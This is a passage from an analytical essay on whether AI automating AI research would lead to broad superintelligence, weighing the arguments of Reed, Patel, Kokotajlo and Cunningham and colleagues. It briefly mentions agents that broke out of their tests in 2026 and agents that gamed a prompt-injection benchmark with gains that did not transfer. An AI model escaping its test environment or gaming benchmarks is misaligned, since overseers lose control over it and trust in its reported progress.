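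The experiments on curated output described earlier support the reply for one or a few rounds of training. Claude Sonnet 5's examples made a slightly more capable model safer, and a small model learned short email tasks from a stronger agent's successes. But the model that learned from share prices, where a guess can be right by luck, lost accuracy under one form of RL, the kind of failure Byrnes predicts. These experiments are much too short to show what would happen over dozens of generations.

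Feedback in AI research varies in speed and reliability. A program can reliably measure how fast a kernel runs, but a promising research direction may take months to produce convincing results, and a bad one can look good for some time. Errors of judgment are therefore the most likely to go unnoticed and compound.

### Skills that a laboratory cannot practise

Checking helps only if there is something to check. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. Reed calls the essay's claims bombastic and partly guesswork, but the argument has clear steps.

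Reed's argument starts from the observation that AI systems become good at what they practise. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. Mechanize, which builds practice environments, says an engineer spends a week on each one, trying to correct a single failure. Reed sees no reason why automating AI research would suddenly end this piecemeal progress. He concedes that RL may generalise better than he thinks, but he would expect AI companies to have shown that by now.

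For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Programming is the main exception, because a published program is the work itself. Reed compares learning other jobs from such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model can write persuasive strategy advice for the game Dominion and still play it badly.

He thinks more efficient learning would not help if the relevant data does not exist. He also thinks past gains in efficiency came largely from better data rather than better algorithms. As an illustration, he suggests imagining how slowly AI would have learned to program if the internet had never existed. He thinks most other kinds of work lack comparable data today.

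Reed gives two reasons to doubt that a laboratory could simulate the missing experience. First, an AI that has never run a restaurant cannot tell whether its simulated restaurant is realistic, so it cannot know whether practicing there helps it run a real one. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. Second, customers reveal what they want only by choosing, so the information does not exist for a simulator to use until someone offers them the product. Reed calls this a Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, but notes that Ludwig von Mises made it first.

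The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An isolated laboratory would keep raising its benchmark scores and might believe it was approaching superintelligence, while its models gained little ability outside the laboratory. Real progress would have to wait for companies to use models throughout the economy and collect the results. A laboratory could instead build its own factories or pay workers to wear cameras, but that would also take time and a lot of money.

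Reed's argument is convincing against a superintelligence that leaves the data centre already expert in everything, but weaker against one that leaves it able to learn quickly. A new employee also starts with no data about the firm, and usually becomes useful within months. Reed replies that nobody could perfect such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But a laboratory already has software, mathematics, games and scientific datasets, and could test whether a method lets a model master an unfamiliar field from a few examples. Success would not guarantee that the model could handle customers or enemies, who react to what it does, but it would show more than an ability to score well on benchmarks.

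Real laboratories aren't sealed either, because they sell their models and can train on the records of customers who agree to share them. Retraining can therefore bring in outside experience, though only as fast as deployment produces it.

Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to how companies use AI internally, and that organisations with data on real economic activity have more bargaining power than they realise. The first point follows less clearly from his argument, because his main exception is software, which includes much of AI research as well as hacking. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 did not need data on ordinary businesses such as restaurants.

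### Sending the copies out to work

Patel also expects deployment to matter most, but he sees it as a source of very rapid progress. Once AI reaches roughly human level, he thinks, further improvement will come mainly from continual learning by copies with real jobs. He takes up a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could bring what they learn at work back to a central model. The developer would combine their lessons by distillation, which means training one model on the output of others. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a newsletter reply to his earlier essay, quotes Patel as saying that this "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" could happen "even if there's no more algorithmic progress".

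Distilling in batches is a form of retraining. The central model could stay frozen between batches, and so could the agents if they kept good enough records. The process Patel describes is therefore more compatible with a succession of frozen models than his criticism of such models suggests, although he expects the agents to learn as they work.

Patel also gives reasons to expect diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might learn nothing new. He wonders whether total learning would follow a power law in the number of copies. If the exponent were 0.3, a figure invented here for illustration, going from a thousand copies to a million would multiply total learning by about eight. Because much of it would overlap, a million weeks of Opus 9's experience would be worth far less than 19,000 years of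 varied work.

Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually and to reach human level perhaps five to ten years after the first partial versions. He thinks other companies would soon copy each advance, so he does not expect any company to pull far ahead by making progress first.

Commenting on Patel's essay, Kokotajlo questioned the comparison between one model and one person. He proposed thinking of all the copies as a corporation within a corporation. This collective might learn from its records or customers that it lacks a useful skill. It could then do the equivalent of thousands of engineers' work to build practice environments, train on them and update the model. Each copy would still learn inefficiently, but the collective would learn new jobs faster than people do.

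A rough calculation with his figures supports this. Kokotajlo supposed that the collective needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person and has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. With 20,000 copies, it gathers the equivalent of one person's year in about 18 days. If building the environments, training and testing take another month, the model learns in about seven weeks what a person learns in a year. Diminishing returns would lengthen this, but the seven weeks would have to grow to more than a year before a person was faster.

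Kokotajlo's reply largely answers Reed's complaint about slow, handmade environments, because AI labour could build them. It does not answer the complaint about grading, since the collective still needs to know which attempts succeeded. Talking to customers is also a form of deployment, so Kokotajlo has not shown that a laboratory could manage without deployment. He concedes that the method fails for a skill like winning a war, because the collective can't send a thousand copies into a thousand wars.

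How much a model can learn from retraining therefore depends on how often a task comes up and how soon anyone can judge the result. The table applies this to five tasks.

| Task | Where scored attempts come from | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code faster | Timers and tests inside the laboratory | Computing power |
| Advising businesses | Thousands of customers at once | Adoption, and customers' willingness to share records |
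| Choosing a recipe for a full-size model | Small models and a few real runs a year | The length of the retraining cycle |
| Designing a better military drone | Prototypes and reports from soldiers | Manufacturing and battlefield testing |
| Winning a war | Almost nowhere | The small number of wars |

The third row is a problem for the loop itself, because a few decisions in AI research are more like those in a war than those in customer service. A thousand copies can train a thousand small models, but no company can let them learn from a thousand full-size pretraining runs. Small models are only a partial substitute. For example, the weak-to-strong method that agents found did not carry over cleanly to a production-scale model.

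Reed thinks current models could already help people design drones better and faster, but he doubts that even a much later Claude could design a superior drone from start to finish without hearing from soldiers or watching its prototypes crash.

### Faster algorithms and slower everything else

Economists can express the same worry as a difference between two kinds of ability. Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated that the feedback loop is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, also analyse a version of their model in which AI has two capabilities. The narrow one helps to improve algorithms, and the broad one produces economic output. Better algorithms raise both, but only the narrow capability feeds back into research.

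The loop can therefore speed up while the rest of the economy sees little of it. Let *E* be the percentage by which the rate of algorithmic improvement rises when the algorithms are already 1% more efficient, counting both the direct effect and the effect through narrow capability. Algorithms speed up without extra staff or chips if *E* is greater than 1. Whether broad capability also speeds up depends on its pass-through, meaning how much of each gain in algorithms reaches it. Let *σ* be the percentage by which the pass-through changes for each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. Broad capability speeds up only if

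*E + σ > 1*

Cunningham and colleagues call *σ* a superelasticity because it measures how an elasticity changes. *σ* could be negative if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to beat people at optimising algorithms but a lack of data holds it back elsewhere.

Suppose, for illustration, that *E* is 1.25 and *σ* is −0.5. After algorithmic efficiency has doubled four times, AI research improves algorithms twice as fast as it did at the start. But the pass-through has fallen to a quarter of its initial value, so broad capability still grows, at half its initial rate.

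The estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect suggest that the pass-through to the Epoch Capabilities Index has been roughly constant, because the score has risen by nearly the same amount each time training compute has multiplied by a given factor. This is some evidence against a sharply negative *σ*. But the index is made up of benchmarks, and Reed objects that benchmarks miss much of what matters outside them.

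They do not claim a clean line between narrow and broad ability. A narrow acceleration would probably cover many tasks that are easy to verify, including much of programming and mathematics. It might bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while progress in messier fields stays slow. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

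Data could limit both pretraining and post-training. Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, but also a 2024 study which found that most of this progress lets models learn more from the same data. Filtering pretraining text seems to them to be a one-time gain. Post-training data might be easier to expand, partly because AI could help build the practice environments. This is Kokotajlo's mechanism, which they treat as a possibility and do not estimate.

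### Which doubts reach AI research itself

Most of Reed's argument does not challenge the basic loop. Making a model cheaper to train does not require knowing how to run a restaurant, and an AI company produces its own records of programming and experiments every day. If Reed is right, successive frozen models could still make AI research much faster, but that would not make them superhuman politicians or generals. Patel's argument about deployment also concerns how AI would improve at the whole range of human jobs.

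The problem of locked-in errors applies wherever models judge their own conclusions, including those about research. Goodhart's law also applies inside the laboratory. The agents that optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark made large gains on it that did not carry over to tests they had never seen. A loop that optimised for its research benchmarks in this way could appear to accelerate without making the next model better at research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that research agents might make steady measurable gains without finding major breakthroughs or developing "taste". If acceleration depends on breakthroughs or taste, it would stop early, even within AI research.

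Narrow progress could also become broad. They give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm for learning efficiently during use. Such an algorithm would end the reliance on frozen models and greatly weaken Reed's objection, because models could learn missing skills soon after they met a new problem.

Byrnes expects a better learning algorithm to arrive eventually, though not through language models building better language models. He told Liron that it could go from near obscurity to radical superintelligence within two years, or even less than one, with little help from recursive self-improvement. Developers could run a million fast copies of the first system that learns as people do. Patel thinks no such system will appear all at once, because companies will improve continual learning bit by bit, as they did with in-context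 learning after GPT-3. That would give other companies and governments years to adapt as each partial version comes out. If Byrnes is right, they can infer little from the limits of retraining about how much warning they will get.
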